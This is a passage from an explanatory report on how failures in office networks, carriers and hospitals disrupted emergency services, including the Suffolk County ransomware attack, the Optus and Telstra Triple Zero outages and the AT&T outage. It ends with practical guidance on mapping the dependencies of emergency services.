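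It could do so because the clerk's network was connected to the others. The committee's report cites a 2017 Microsoft assessment of the county's login directory. According to a summary by Breached.Company, a security news site, Microsoft found "minimal protection against lateral movement", meaning an intruder who got into one part could easily spread to others. In February 2022 a security firm, CyberDefenses, gave nearly every part of the county network the worst possible risk rating. The county's technology commissioner did not pass the firm's report on to the legislature.

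To protect its emergency services, Suffolk paid in 2019 for a security check that concentrated on the police, the fire and rescue service and the information technology department, according to the county's announcement at the time. The announcement does not mention the clerk's office, and Breached.Company reports that the check left it out. Police dispatch did not need the clerk's property records in order to work, but an intruder among those records could still put dispatch out of action. This kind of risk is easy to miss when a limited budget is spent, naturally enough, on the departments that seem most important.

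### The shutdown of 8 September 2022

Staff had several warnings. In June, an FBI agent told the county about signs of malicious software. Newsday reported that the county's detection program produced so many alerts that technicians sent them to spam folders. On the afternoon of 7 September, the clerk's technology manager wrote to the county's security coordinator about three alerts in one day, two of them for malicious activity.

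The ransom note began to circulate among staff at 10:53 the next morning. At 11:18 the clerk's office told the county's technology commissioner that it was under attack and had cut off all outside access to its systems. Newsday established from emails that the rest of the county, with nearly 600 servers, stayed connected until after 4 p.m. Lisa Black, the chief deputy county executive, later told a conference that she had been on a video call when the clerk and the commissioner each phoned her, and that she asked both if she could call back.

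Black's superiors and critics disagreed about how much harm the delay did. The county comptroller argued that disconnecting early had saved the clerk's backup copies. An outside computer scientist thought the hackers had probably taken most of the data before that day. The county attributed the delay to its network being much larger than the clerk's, with several departments running parts of it.

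Unit 42 found that the ransomware had hit 71 systems in the county government, the clerk's office and the health department. It classed 139 of the county's roughly 10,000 systems as compromised, or fewer than 2%, a figure that Black also gave in Newsday's *Former Steve Bellone deputy defends Suffolk County cyberhack response*. Officials shut down all the county's systems because nobody knew at the time which ones were clean.

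### Two weeks without dispatch software

The police dispatch computers were among the systems that officials cut off. Mathew Lewis, the police chief of operations, said, "I wouldn't call them down, I would call them walled off". In News 12's *Officials* (2022), he explains that the police had isolated every computer that exchanged data with an outside system, to keep intruders out. This is the best evidence that the dispatch software stopped because of a precaution, not because ransomware had locked it.

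Residents could still call 911, and county officials said the 911 system had not gone down, according to a report five days into the shutdown. But call-takers no longer saw a caller's details on the screen. They wrote down each incident by hand, and staff carried the notes to dispatchers elsewhere in the building. Dispatchers could not send the details to the screens in patrol cars, so they read them out over the radio, which still worked. The county's internet-based phones had also failed, and according to Black's account in Newsday, Suffolk asked neighbouring Nassau County for old analogue ones.

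The dispatch software came back on Thursday 22 September, two weeks after the shutdown, according to a county spokeswoman quoted in Newsday's *Suffolk*. CNA (2025), a research organisation, wrote that the dispatch computers were out for "several weeks", but the spokeswoman named the day and was speaking days after the event. Messenger Papers' summary of the legislature's report adds only that the attack affected 911 operations.

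Police said response times did not increase and they had regularly practised the paper system. They had good reason to reassure the public, and they gave no figures in these statements to support the claim about response times. Working on paper clearly took more people. The Suffolk Times' *Ripple effects of ransomware attack against Suffolk County continue* (2022) reports that New York City's police lent five call-takers for each shift. One of them took a call from a family whose baby was arriving, and a county dispatcher talked the father through the birth before the ambulance came.

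In Suffolk, a breach in an office network led officials to switch off police dispatch software that would otherwise have kept running. They had good reasons for doing so, and the 911 service as a whole went on answering calls and sending crews. The case is a well-documented example of a problem in an ordinary office disabling part of an emergency service.

### The dispute over blame

Steve Bellone, the county executive at the time, blamed the clerk's office. He argued that it had failed to repair a known flaw, so the hackers got inside before the county's better defences could stop them. He also complained, according to The Record, that the clerk's separate technology department had made it easy to withhold information. But he accepted some responsibility, for not hiring a head of information security and not bringing the county's networks together under one secure system.

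The clerk, Judith Pascale, answered that her office had asked for a new firewall and the county had refused. Emails support her claim about the request. A county committee turned down the hardware firewall she wanted, and the cheaper software version her office eventually accepted was not in place until after the attack. Her technology director, Peter Schlussler, wrote a 157-page account that he said would show "numerous and repeated failings" by the county's technology leaders, according to *Suffolk officials seek report by clerk IT director in cyberattack probe* (Yonkunas, 2023).

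County officials also said that the clerk's office had asked for the pass-through, which Schlussler denied. The legislature's committee could not determine who had asked, but it found that only the county's technology department could create the exception and that the department should have refused any such request.

Neither investigation was fully independent. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which had supplied the county's security products, and its report did not explain why those products failed to detect the hackers as they spread. Bellone was a Democrat and the legislature had a Republican majority, although members of both parties sat on the committee and approved its report 6–0. Newsday reports that the committee played down the Log4j flaw that Unit 42 had stressed and gave more weight to the pass-through. The committee attributed most of the damage to "a failure of leadership",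 including the lack of a cyberattack response plan.

The two explanations are compatible, since the hackers could have exploited an unrepaired flaw through an unguarded route. Both explain only how the hackers got in. Dispatch stopped because it shared a network with the clerk and could not safely run without the county's protection. Perfect maintenance in the clerk's office would have prevented this attack, but the next one could have come through any other department on the same network.

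### Baggage systems at the Port of Seattle

The Port of Seattle is a local government body that owns Seattle-Tacoma International Airport, marinas and cruise terminals. A 2024 cyberattack on the Port started with one infected laptop. According to Airport Improvement's *Cyberattack Setbacks Lead to Process Refinements, Renewed Precautions at Seattle-Tacoma Int'l* (2026), security software failed to remove all the malicious files, and someone reconnected the laptop to the office network. Over several months, hackers spread from there to the network that controls automated equipment.

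On 23 August the Port's security staff noticed a single alert. At about 1 a.m. the next day they saw hackers active in the servers and tried to force them out, but more attackers kept joining. Staff then shut down the Port's systems one by one in less than an hour. By then the hackers had encrypted only some of the data. They had apparently planned to strike a week later, over a holiday weekend.

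The shutdown itself caused part of the disruption. Lance Lyttle, the airport's managing director, told a US Senate committee that both the attack and the Port's response had hindered services. In *Aviation Cybersecurity Threats* (2024), he lists check-in kiosks, shared ticketing desks, display boards, public Wi-Fi and the baggage messaging system, which tells airport equipment and staff which flight each bag belongs to. The Port of Seattle's *Employees Pitched in during the SEA Cyberattack* (2024) directly attributes the loss of displays, bag tags and boarding passes to the decision to disconnect from the internet.

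Staff wrote bag tags by hand and moved more than 7,000 bags manually in the first days. Most of the airport's operating systems were working again within a week. Rebuilding the rest took months, partly because the Port had lost its login directory and most employees could not open everyday programs. Lyttle told the Senate in September 2024 that the Port's backups were largely intact. But its security managers later told Airport Improvement that the hackers had compromised the main backups, and that the Port recovered its files from copies an engineer happened to have stored on an old system.

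The airport's larger airlines were much less affected. Alaska and Delta, which carried 76% of the airport's passengers, checked people in over their own networks. Federal agencies responsible for air traffic, security screening and border control also had separate systems. The long queues were at the international and low-cost airlines that rented the Port's shared desks. Separate systems protected the larger airlines from an intruder in the Port's network, but not from every failure. CrowdStrike's update had disrupted many of them five weeks earlier.

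### From lost Wi-Fi to crowded mobile networks

When the airport lost Wi-Fi, passengers switched to mobile data to look up their flights. The extra traffic overwhelmed the mobile networks around the airport, and the Port had to bring in additional equipment. A map of the Port's own systems would not have shown that losing Wi-Fi could overload the mobile networks. The Port's communications staff, who had lost email and depended on their mobile phones, struggled to get messages out. They relied on a colleague at home who had working Wi-Fi and was already logged in to the airport's social media accounts.

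Help for a person who collapses in a terminal also depends on the mobile network, because bystanders will probably call 911 from their own phones. Networks normally give voice calls priority over web traffic, and emergency calls rank higher still, so an emergency call is more likely than a flight search to get through when the network is congested. None of the accounts of the Seattle attack mentions a failed 911 call. It is therefore only a possibility that losing office Wi-Fi could disrupt emergency calls by pushing more traffic onto the mobile network. A planner could check this by asking the mobile carriers how much spare capacity they have at the site.

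### Whether the Port's emergency dispatch failed

The Port has its own police and fire departments, so a failure of their dispatch systems would have been serious. No such failure is mentioned in Lyttle's testimony, Airport Improvement's long account or the Port of Seattle's *Port Cyberattack Archive* (2025). The archive preserves the Port's public updates from the time, which do mention smaller failures. When the phone lines at its marinas failed, for example, the Port published mobile numbers and a radio channel. It would probably also have told the public if people could not reach its police. But it had reason to keep quiet about weaknesses in its security services during an attack, so the lack of any mention does not rule out a dispatch failure.

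On the available evidence, this is one of the cases in which business systems failed but the emergency service kept working. It is unclear whether Port dispatch ran on a separate network or staff switched to a fallback.

There is no documented case of baggage software itself disabling an emergency service. In Seattle, the baggage system was among the systems disrupted, along with the displays and the Wi-Fi. A fault in the baggage software alone would only have delayed suitcases. The danger came from the network and logins it relied on, which any of the Port's other programs could equally have exposed.

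### Why a precaution can last for weeks

Staff can disconnect a network in minutes or hours, but reconnecting it takes longer because they have to show that each system is clean, reset its passwords and make sure that nothing it connects to is still infected. Seattle's airlines would not reconnect their data to the airport's display boards until they were satisfied that the Port's systems were secure. Suffolk restored services in order of importance and put police dispatch first, but it still needed two weeks.

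An attack on the emergency centre itself can disrupt dispatch for less time than an attack elsewhere. In January 2024, ransomware got into the 911 centre of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, and its dispatch software was down for nine days, according to WHYY's *Bucks County's 911 dispatch system up and running after 9-day outage*. Suffolk's dispatchers worked on paper for five days longer, even though their computers were apparently clean. Two cases are too few for a general rule, and the systems may have differed in many ways.

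The shutdown may still have been justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disconnecting as a precaution forces a call centre to work on paper for 14 days, and that ransomware in its dispatch software would force it to do so for 56. If disconnecting reliably keeps the ransomware out, it reduces the expected number of days on paper whenever the chance of infection is above 14 in 56, or 25%. With hackers active on the same network, an official could reasonably put the chance higher. If the centre could reconnect safely after two days, disconnecting would be worthwhile at any chance above about 4%. Being able to reconnect quickly and safely therefore makes it easier to shut down early, when it does the most good.

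After the attack in Suffolk, a state agency supplied a separate firewall that let the police run their dispatch software again while the rest of the county's network was still unsafe. There is no apparent technical reason the county could not have installed one beforehand.

John Kennedy, the Suffolk County comptroller, who pays the county's bills, said his office kept functioning because he had already set up its own secure systems. Kennedy was a political opponent of the county executive and was defending his own record, and he did have to stop wire transfers and write cheques for a time. If he was right, the county's accounts office was better prepared to work without the county network than its police dispatchers were.

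Colonial Pipeline's managers faced a similar choice in 2021 when they stopped a pipeline that the hackers had apparently not reached. In all three organisations, the people who ordered the shutdown had to decide within hours, with little idea of how far the intruders had got. With a list of systems ranked by importance, they would have known what to restore first. To decide what they could safely leave running, they also needed to know which systems shared a network or a login with the infected machines, and whether each could work alone.

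## Overload, wrong data and failures that raise no alarm

A list of shared networks and logins shows which systems are connected, but not how many phones will try to reconnect at once after a fault, whether a caller's location will reach the dispatcher, or where ambulances will go when a hospital turns them away. Emergency calls can also fail while a system carries most of its traffic and appears to its owner to be working normally.

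### When every phone reconnects at once

At 2:42 a.m. Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a piece of equipment to its mobile network during routine night work. An employee had configured the equipment wrongly, and no colleague had checked the configuration, although AT&T's procedures required it. Other equipment passed the error on. Three minutes later the network went into "protect mode", which keeps a fault from spreading, and disconnected every phone.

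The FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024) found that the outage cut off service to more than 125 million devices, blocked more than 92 million voice calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to 911.

Engineers took almost two hours to undo the change, but full service took at least 12 hours to return. A phone must register, or identify itself to the network, before it can make ordinary calls. When AT&T lifted protect mode, all the disconnected phones tried to register at once and overloaded its registration systems. Engineers shut off access to congested systems and restarted some of them. Registrations returned to normal at 12:30 p.m., but some 911 calls kept failing during the afternoon.

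However quickly engineers find the original fault, the length of such a recovery depends on how fast the network can register phones. If it could register 12 million an hour (an invented figure), 125 million phones would take more than ten hours. Phones that get no answer try again, and each attempt uses capacity, which lengthens the wait.

AT&T gave priority to FirstNet, the service it runs for police, fire and ambulance crews. This helped the crews but not the people trying to call them. FirstNet's equipment was working again by 5 a.m., although AT&T did not start telling FirstNet customers about the outage until 5:53.

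The FCC found that AT&T had set up its network to enter protect mode but had not prepared for the surge of phones trying to register afterwards. Putting a carrier's registration system on a diagram records only that the system exists. Planners would also need the carrier to tell them how long it would take to register all its customers, starting with none registered.

### Phones held by a failed network

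A phone that cannot use its own carrier should connect an emergency call through any other network in range. Australians call this "camping on", and many phones show "SOS" when only emergency calls are possible. During the AT&T outage, phones in this state could reach 911 if they attached to another carrier's tower, but the call failed if they attached to an AT&T tower.

AT&T's towers kept transmitting and broadcast government emergency alerts throughout the outage, but they were cut off from the equipment that handled voice calls. A phone could therefore detect a usable signal from a network that could not deliver its call.

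A carrier can "wilt" its towers, which means powering down their signals so that phones look for another network. When Optus, an Australian carrier, suffered a national outage in November 2023, its 3G towers failed to wilt. The Australian government understood this to be the main reason some emergency calls failed, according to the Minister for Communications' *Bean Review nationwide Optus outage* (2024). iTnews' *Optus penalised $12m for Triple Zero failures* reports that the regulator penalised Optus because emergency calls from 2,145 people had failed.

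Wilting is a harder choice when a network has only partly failed, because it would also cut off customers whose calls still work. The FCC (2020) reported that at least 41% of all calls failed during a T-Mobile outage in June 2020, so more than half may have gone through. At least 23,621 calls to 911 failed, nearly as many as in AT&T's total loss of voice service in 2024.

### The Optus outage of September 2025

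Optus had another failure on 18 September 2025, which affected almost nothing except emergency calls. Its board commissioned an independent review from Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company. The trade newsletter CommsDay reported her findings in articles that TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, republished.

Optus had hired Nokia to help run its network, and Nokia was upgrading 18 firewalls. The first 15 upgrades went well, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a software engineer's commentary on the review. Before the sixteenth, at an exchange in South Australia, an Optus engineer had doubts about the instructions and decided to isolate the firewall "to err on the side of caution". Isolating a firewall takes it out of service, so someone has to divert its traffic first, but nobody did.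 In six earlier upgrades of the same type, engineers had not isolated the firewall.

Nokia's staff then chose a written procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include the diversion, although they had used a newer procedure at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia rated the work as both urgent and "no impact", which exempted the work from a deeper engineering review. The equipment inventory listed the firewall as "low risk", so the plan did not go to the senior committee that examines risky changes.

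This rating is an example of hidden criticality, because emergency calls from South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales depended on the gateway the engineers were about to lock.

They locked the gateway shortly after midnight. Ordinary calls failed briefly, until phones registered with another gateway. But a phone has to try to register again for each call to 000 (Triple Zero), Australia's emergency number. Each time, the phone had to try another gateway, another carrier or another type of radio signal, and most attempts failed, so customers who could make ordinary calls probably couldn't call an ambulance.

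### Silence on the line

Schott's review linked these failures to a timer in Optus's network that limited how long an emergency call could try to connect. Optus had cut the limit from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google phones could not reach 000 again after a failed call. The shorter limit was meant to let phones retry sooner. Other Australian carriers allowed between 150 and 600 seconds, and Optus has since gone back to 600.

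Laboratory tests showed how the timer affected different phones. If the network rejected an iPhone's call within ten seconds, the phone usually tried a second route and often succeeded. If the network did not respond, the phone began looking for a 3G network, but Australia's carriers had closed theirs. Some phones then connected through another carrier after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Samsung phones followed a different sequence but often took as long.

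A quick rejection therefore served callers better than no response. According to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*, Schott thought few people in an emergency would wait up to a minute while hearing only silence. That is a reasonable guess, but the laboratory tests measured how phones behaved and could not show how many callers hung up too soon. The review called for further investigation of why phones failed to switch.

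### Warnings that nobody connected

The first alert came within minutes of the engineers locking the gateway, and Nokia's staff assumed the planned work had caused it. A second followed about half an hour later. Optus opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the alert was related to the firewall, but neither company investigated further. Checks after the work showed call failure rates rising when they should have been falling, which the engineers also missed.

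Two days later, Optus chief executive Stephen Rue said the company's measurements had looked normal after the change and that it did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. According to Schott, Optus did monitor calls to 000, but only as a national total, which hid the failures in particular states.

Telstra, whose operators answer 000 calls for the whole country, saw nothing wrong either, because the blocked calls never reached its answering centre. It told a Senate inquiry that it had no evidence of missed or failed calls there, in a submission quoted in iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

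Between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., five customers contacted Optus to report that they could not reach 000. All five described the problem correctly, and one also asked for advice about buying a new phone. Staff followed a script about whether the customer was in immediate danger and passed on none of the complaints.

Optus tested 000 calls only after South Australia's ambulance service alerted it at 1:31 p.m. It declared a major incident 20 minutes later and told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 p.m. Service returned within minutes. Optus had also spread the work over two nights, leaving the gateway locked in between. If Nokia had done the work in one session, the gateway would have been locked for about six hours instead of about 14.

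Schott attributed the mistakes to "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor discipline in following procedures. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineer who did the work was correctly following an old procedure that colleagues had chosen and reviewed. On this view, Schott should have asked why the procedure looked right to those colleagues and why a real alarm looked like a side effect of the work.

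The objection is strong for that engineer but weaker for the staff who missed planning meetings or rated the change as having no impact, because better discipline might have helped there. But even careful staff would not have seen a failure in South Australia from a national call count.

### How many calls failed and how many people died

Optus first reported 10 affected calls, according to The Daily Aus' *Optus to adopt all recommendations from independent review*. Six days after the outage, a government situation report in the Department of Infrastructure's *FOI 26-187* put the number at 624, with two more in New South Wales.

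Schott's review settled on 605 attempted calls, of which 150 connected: 84 by another route within Optus and 66 through Telstra or TPG, the other two main carriers. The remaining 455, or 75%, failed. Some press accounts give 605 as the number of failures, but that figure includes the calls that connected. The Senate inquiry used the same figures as the review in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

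The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) regulates the country's phone companies. In July 2026 it took Optus to court over 1,005 alleged breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the right destination (ACMA, 2026). One failed call could breach both duties, so 1,005 is not another count of failed calls.

Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Optus later linked it to two. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, and a link does not prove that a connected call would have saved either person. The best-supported figures are 455 failed call attempts and two deaths connected with the outage.

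### Medical alarms overload the caller database

The emergency call centre itself can also fail because of equipment that its operator neither owns nor needs. Early on 1 March 2024, many medical alarms in Australia, which patients use to summon help, restarted and reconnected to Telstra's mobile network. None was calling 000, but each registered on the channel that carries emergency calls in case it needed to make one.

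Each registration sent a location record to Telstra's 000 answering centre. A main database and its backup stored these records, and both received more simultaneous connections than they could handle. A hidden software fault then kept them from recovering, according to ACMA's *Investigation Report* (2024). As with the CrowdStrike update, the backup gave no protection because the same fault affected both systems. Telstra also thought security tasks running at the same time might have added to the load.

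The two databases supplied each caller's name, address and mobile location. They also stored the main list of contact numbers for the police, fire and ambulance services, so a single overload removed both the caller's details and the usual way to transfer the call.

In its public account, *Our Triple Zero outage*, Telstra says caller identification supplies the caller's phone number and location and is necessary for transferring a call. The regulator's more precise findings were that the phone number still appeared on the operators' screens, and that they transferred most calls by asking where the emergency was and using a backup contact list. Losing the caller's details slowed the operators, but they had to use the backup because they had lost the main contact list.

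Eight of the 24 numbers on the backup list were wrong. For those services, operators wrote down the caller's details and supervisors passed them on by phone or email so the service could ring the caller back. Telstra had also miscopied the email address for the centre that handles police, fire and ambulance calls in Victoria, and took 13 minutes to correct it.

| What happened to the 494 calls | Number |
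|---|---|
| Operator transferred the call using the backup list | 346 |
| Supervisor passed on the details for a call back | 127 |
| Caller no longer needed help | 21 |

The disruption lasted about 90 minutes, and Telstra paid a penalty of more than A$3 million. Critical Communications Review's *Telstra pays $1.9m fine following emergency call failure* reports that a man in Victoria died of a cardiac arrest during this period, but does not establish whether a faster transfer would have saved him.

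Lists of what an answering centre needs seldom include medical alarms, because the centre can work without them. But alarms can disrupt the centre by sending it a sudden surge of traffic, so they should be listed as a possible cause of disruption. The same list should include other sources of sudden traffic, such as the airport passengers in Seattle who crowded onto mobile networks after losing Wi-Fi.

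### Missing locations and a wrong date

Some of the same information disappeared in the United States on 15 June 2026, when an outage affected location services in several states. In Arizona it lasted from 2:15 to 3:55 p.m., according to KJZZ's *Hobbs office says 911 call issue in Arizona is fully resolved* (2026). The governor's office estimated, based on normal call numbers, that as many as 2,000 calls came in during that time, including those that connected. Only Pima County reported dropped calls.

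In Washington State that afternoon, some calls stalled and others reached dispatchers without location data. Agencies rerouted calls and published backup numbers, according to Hoodline's *Statewide Glitch Scrambles 911 Across Washington Before Lines Come Back* (2026). Each call uses the location service twice, so one fault there could plausibly cause both problems.

Arizona officials said the cause was outside the state's own system and that they would receive a full analysis in July. These early accounts do not identify the component that failed, so it is unclear whether the failure began in a business system.

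Wrong data can be more disruptive than missing data, because other systems may act on it. On 8 July 2026 an old time server in Telstra's network reset its clock to 2009. The wrong date spread from Melbourne through the core of the mobile network, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra outage exposed years of weaknesses in network timing, audit finds*. Parts of the network then rejected phones that tried to connect, even though there was capacity for them.

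Information Age's *Telstra ignored warning signs before massive outage* (2026) reports that the outage affected 8.8 million phone users over two days. Telstra told a Senate hearing that 604 emergency calls had encountered an error, according to *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a statement by The Nationals, an opposition party. That count may include calls that connected on a later attempt. The statement also reports that the outage disrupted Victoria's V/Line passenger rail network for more than a day, and payment terminals at up to 80,000 businesses.

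The emergency calls, payment terminals and trains failed from a shared cause, because all of them relied on a mobile network that had the wrong date. Neither the terminals nor the trains caused the calls to fail. The supplier had warned Telstra about the software fault. Independent investigators found that nobody at Telstra was clearly responsible for the timing system and that the company had not treated it as high-risk. Telstra accepted that a new server costing A$30,000 might have prevented the outage.

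### Patients move to the next hospital

A failure can also spread without any technical connection, when people go elsewhere for help. On 1 May 2021, ransomware hit a San Diego hospital group that accounted for about a quarter of the region's inpatient discharges. Ambulances and patients went to other hospitals whose computers were working normally.

In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully, Chan and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on two emergency departments at a separate organisation nearby. They compared 19,857 visits across the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks of attack and recovery, and the four weeks after that.

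| Measure at the two neighbouring departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks during |
|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Arrivals by ambulance | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without being seen | 158 | 360 |
| Median time in the waiting room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Median stay of patients later admitted | 614 minutes | 822 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

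Visits rose by 15%, but the typical wait rose by almost half and the number of patients who gave up waiting more than doubled. A busy department has few spare beds and staff, so a modest number of extra patients can cause long delays. The new arrivals also needed more care than average, since ambulance arrivals rose by 35% and stroke patients need urgent treatment.

In the four weeks after the attack, the departments still saw about 239 patients a day, 21 more than before it, so part of the increase during the attack may have come from a general rise in emergency visits that spring. Some patients may also have kept away from the affected hospitals for a while after the attack. The timing and the jump in ambulance arrivals make it likely that the attack caused much of the crowding, but the study cannot show exactly how much.

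Emergency call centres face the same problem when they rely on a neighbour as their fallback. During AT&T's outage in March 2017, a backup centre tried to connect 911 calls by hand but received more than it could handle, according to the Associated Press' *FCC*. A fallback agreement needs to state how many extra calls or patients the neighbour can take, and for how long.

### Signals that would have shown the failures sooner

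The most useful measure for a phone network is the share of emergency calls that connect, counted separately for each region. Optus's customers in the affected areas made 605 attempts in about 14 hours, an average of 43 an hour, with about 33 of them failing each hour. If Optus normally carried 400 emergency calls an hour nationally (an invented figure), the number connected would have dropped by only 8%, which could be mistaken for a quiet hour. In the affected areas, only 25% of attempts connected.

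A regional alarm could have worked quickly even with so few calls. If 2% of attempts normally fail, independently of each other, the chance that five or more of any ten attempts fail is less than one in a million, so an alarm set at that level would almost never go off by accident. At 43 attempts an hour, ten attempts take about 14 minutes. A real alarm would need adjusting because calls are rarer after midnight and one person may try repeatedly, but it could still have alerted Optus many hours before the ambulance service did.

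The carrier has to measure this, because an answering centre cannot count calls that never reach it. The measure misses phones that cannot attempt a call, so detecting those failures requires other signals.

| Failure | Early signal | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, February 2024 | Number of registered phones, and how fast it recovers | Carrier |
| Optus, September 2025 | Share of emergency calls connected in each region | Carrier |
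| Telstra, March 2024 | Database connections close to their limit | Answering centre |
| Location outage, June 2026 | Share of calls that arrive with a location | 911 network and call centres |
| Telstra, July 2026 | Difference between the time server and an independent clock | Carrier |
| San Diego, May 2021 | Ambulance arrivals and waiting times across the region | Ambulance service and hospitals |

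An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. In the 2014 US outage, the monitoring software gave the fault a low priority, and the AWS billing alarm neither stopped the calculation nor alerted an engineer. Optus and Nokia received alerts about the affected equipment on the night of the failure but explained them away. One remedy is to pause planned work whenever an alert appears on the equipment involved, until someone has made a successful emergency test call from the area that equipment serves.

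Customer complaints can also reveal a failure. Five in four hours is very few for a company of Optus's size, but the company can make one test call to check a report that 000 does not work. Staff need instructions to pass on the first such report, even if the customer is no longer in danger.

Since the outage, Optus has expanded its automated call testing and set up a team to watch emergency calls constantly, according to The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure*. Schott also suggested that customers test their own phones by calling 000, but noted that carriers must minimise calls that are not genuine under Australian rules. Carriers can avoid most of that conflict by arranging automated tests with the answering centre, and can repeat those tests after every change.

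Fallbacks need testing in the same way, because a wrong number on a backup list causes no trouble until someone needs it. Eight of the 24 entries on Telstra's list were wrong, and one person could have found them in an afternoon by phoning every number.

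## How to build a dependency map

Staff can test a backup list only if they know the service relies on it. A dependency map records which systems a service needs, what can disrupt them, and how long the service can run without each one. A spreadsheet is enough for a small organisation. The examples below come from a fictional county with two emergency call centres, A and B, each of which takes over if the other fails.

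### Name the service and its longest tolerable interruption

A dependency map starts from a service the public receives, such as a call-taker answering a 911 call or a crew getting the right address. The office network is a poor starting point because a list of what the network needs does not show who would be harmed if it failed.

Each service then needs a limit on how long an interruption can last before the harm becomes unacceptable. UK financial regulators call this limit an impact tolerance, and their way of setting one would also suit a call centre. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, suggests that a firm imagine the service stopped for a given time, judge the harm, and lengthen the time until the harm would be too great. The firm ignores what caused the interruption and how likely it was. The limit has to hold at the busiest times, and it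 can also include a quantity, such as the number of calls that may go unanswered. The county would set a much shorter limit for answering calls than for its dispatch software, because dispatchers can work on paper for a while.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat customers, notes in *Operational resilience* that staff still have to clear the backlog after they restore a service. Repairs therefore have to be quicker than the limit on disruption. If a call centre can tolerate ten minutes of disruption and needs four to ring back the callers it missed, it has six minutes for the repair.

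### Trace backwards

The mapper lists what the service needs at its last step, then what each of those things needs, and so on. A crew gets its orders from a dispatcher, who needs the dispatch software. The dispatcher logs in to that software through the login directory, so the directory goes on the map too. The FCA's mapping rule, *SYSC 15A.4 Mapping*, lists five kinds of things to look for: people, processes, technology, facilities and information. For the login directory, these might include the one administrator who knows how to restart it and the room where the server stands.

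Argonne National Laboratory's *Analysis of Critical Infrastructure Dependencies and Interdependencies* divides dependencies into upstream (the organisation relies on outside suppliers), internal, and downstream (others rely on the organisation). Tracing backwards covers the upstream and internal dependencies. Downstream dependencies also matter to the county, because centre B has to know how many calls it will receive if centre A fails.

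A second Argonne report, *Regional Resiliency Assessment Program Dependency Analysis Framework*, recommends combining this top-down work with a bottom-up analysis. For the county, that could mean checking whether each system in its full inventory, including those rated unimportant, connects to anything already on the map. This is slow, but it can find links that a backward trace misses.

### Record each dependency

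The record below describes the county's login directory. The first six fields are the essential ones.

| Field | Entry for the login directory |
|---|---|
| What the service needs | A check of each user's name and password at sign-in |
| Who runs it | County technology department, with a night-time phone number |
| How long the service lasts without it | Until the next shift tries to sign in |
| Fallback | Paper forms; moving to the other centre does not help, because it uses the same directory |
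| Who else uses it | Payroll, libraries, utility billing |
| What staff need to restart it | Server, power, correct clock, and an administrator's password that works when the directory is down |
| What can disrupt it | Overload by another user, a wrong clock, a bad update |
| Evidence and date | Configuration file and interview, with the date of each |
| Owner and next review | A named person and a date |

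People building dependency maps often pay too little attention to what they need to restart a system. In June 2019 a wrongly applied change cut the capacity of Google's network in several US regions. Engineers soon found the cause, but the congestion also slowed their attempts to correct the settings, according to Google's account, which SAFECOM and NCSWIC quote. A county's repairs can also depend on the system that failed, for example if the password for repairing the login directory is stored in a program that staff log in to through that directory.

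Records for suppliers need more detail. *Mapping your supply chain*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends recording subcontractors and how they connect to one another, the information that passes between supplier and customer, whom to contact about security, and the dates of the last and next assessments.

### Add what can disrupt each one

Next, the mapper looks at each item and identifies anything the emergency service doesn't need that could still stop the item or make it misbehave. The cases described so far suggest where to look.

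| Question | Documented case |
|---|---|
| Who else uses it, and could they use it up? | Medical alarms overloaded Telstra's caller databases |
| Who can change it? | A CrowdStrike update crashed dispatch computers |
| Who can switch it off or slow it down? | Suffolk County officials disconnected police dispatch; Verizon slowed a fire department's connection |
| Where does its data come from? | An old time server gave Telstra's mobile network a date in 2009 |
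| Where will people or traffic go if something else fails? | Airport passengers in Seattle crowded onto mobile networks |

People can imagine almost any system disrupting any other, so to keep the map usable, each entry should name a mechanism that somebody can check. For example, an engineer who reads "Billing sends requests to the login directory, and nothing limits their number" knows where to look, whereas "Billing might affect dispatch" is too vague.

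### Decide where to stop

Every item depends on something else, so a trace could continue as far as the coal mine that supplies the power station. The NCSC advises large organisations to start with direct contractors and to weigh the value of going further against the cost. The PRA asks for as much detail as a firm needs to find its vulnerabilities and test its tolerances. Both approaches are sensible, but neither specifies how many levels to trace.

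A map that stops at the first supplier can miss important dependencies. *Managing Critical Infrastructure Interdependence through Economic Input-Output Methods*, a study based on models of the US economy, found that the strongest links between infrastructure sectors were often at the second or third level of the supply chain. Between transport and power generation, these indirect links were up to ten times as large as the direct ones. The study looked at whole sectors, so the ratio does not apply to one county's software, but the cases above often involve a hidden second level. Washington State, for example, hired CenturyLink, but the counter that reached its limit belonged to CenturyLink's supplier, Intrado.

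The mapper can stop tracing a dependency once staff have tried a fallback that would keep the service running for longer than the failed item would take to repair or replace. The staff roster, for example, meets this test if a supervisor keeps a printed copy. If a supplier will not answer, the mapper writes "unknown", because readers could mistake a blank for no dependency.

A dependency map should include any system that can disrupt dispatch, even one that dispatch can run without indefinitely, such as utility billing. The mapper should follow the links between that system and dispatch until they reach a tested barrier, such as separate equipment or a cap on requests.

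### Give each record an owner and a date

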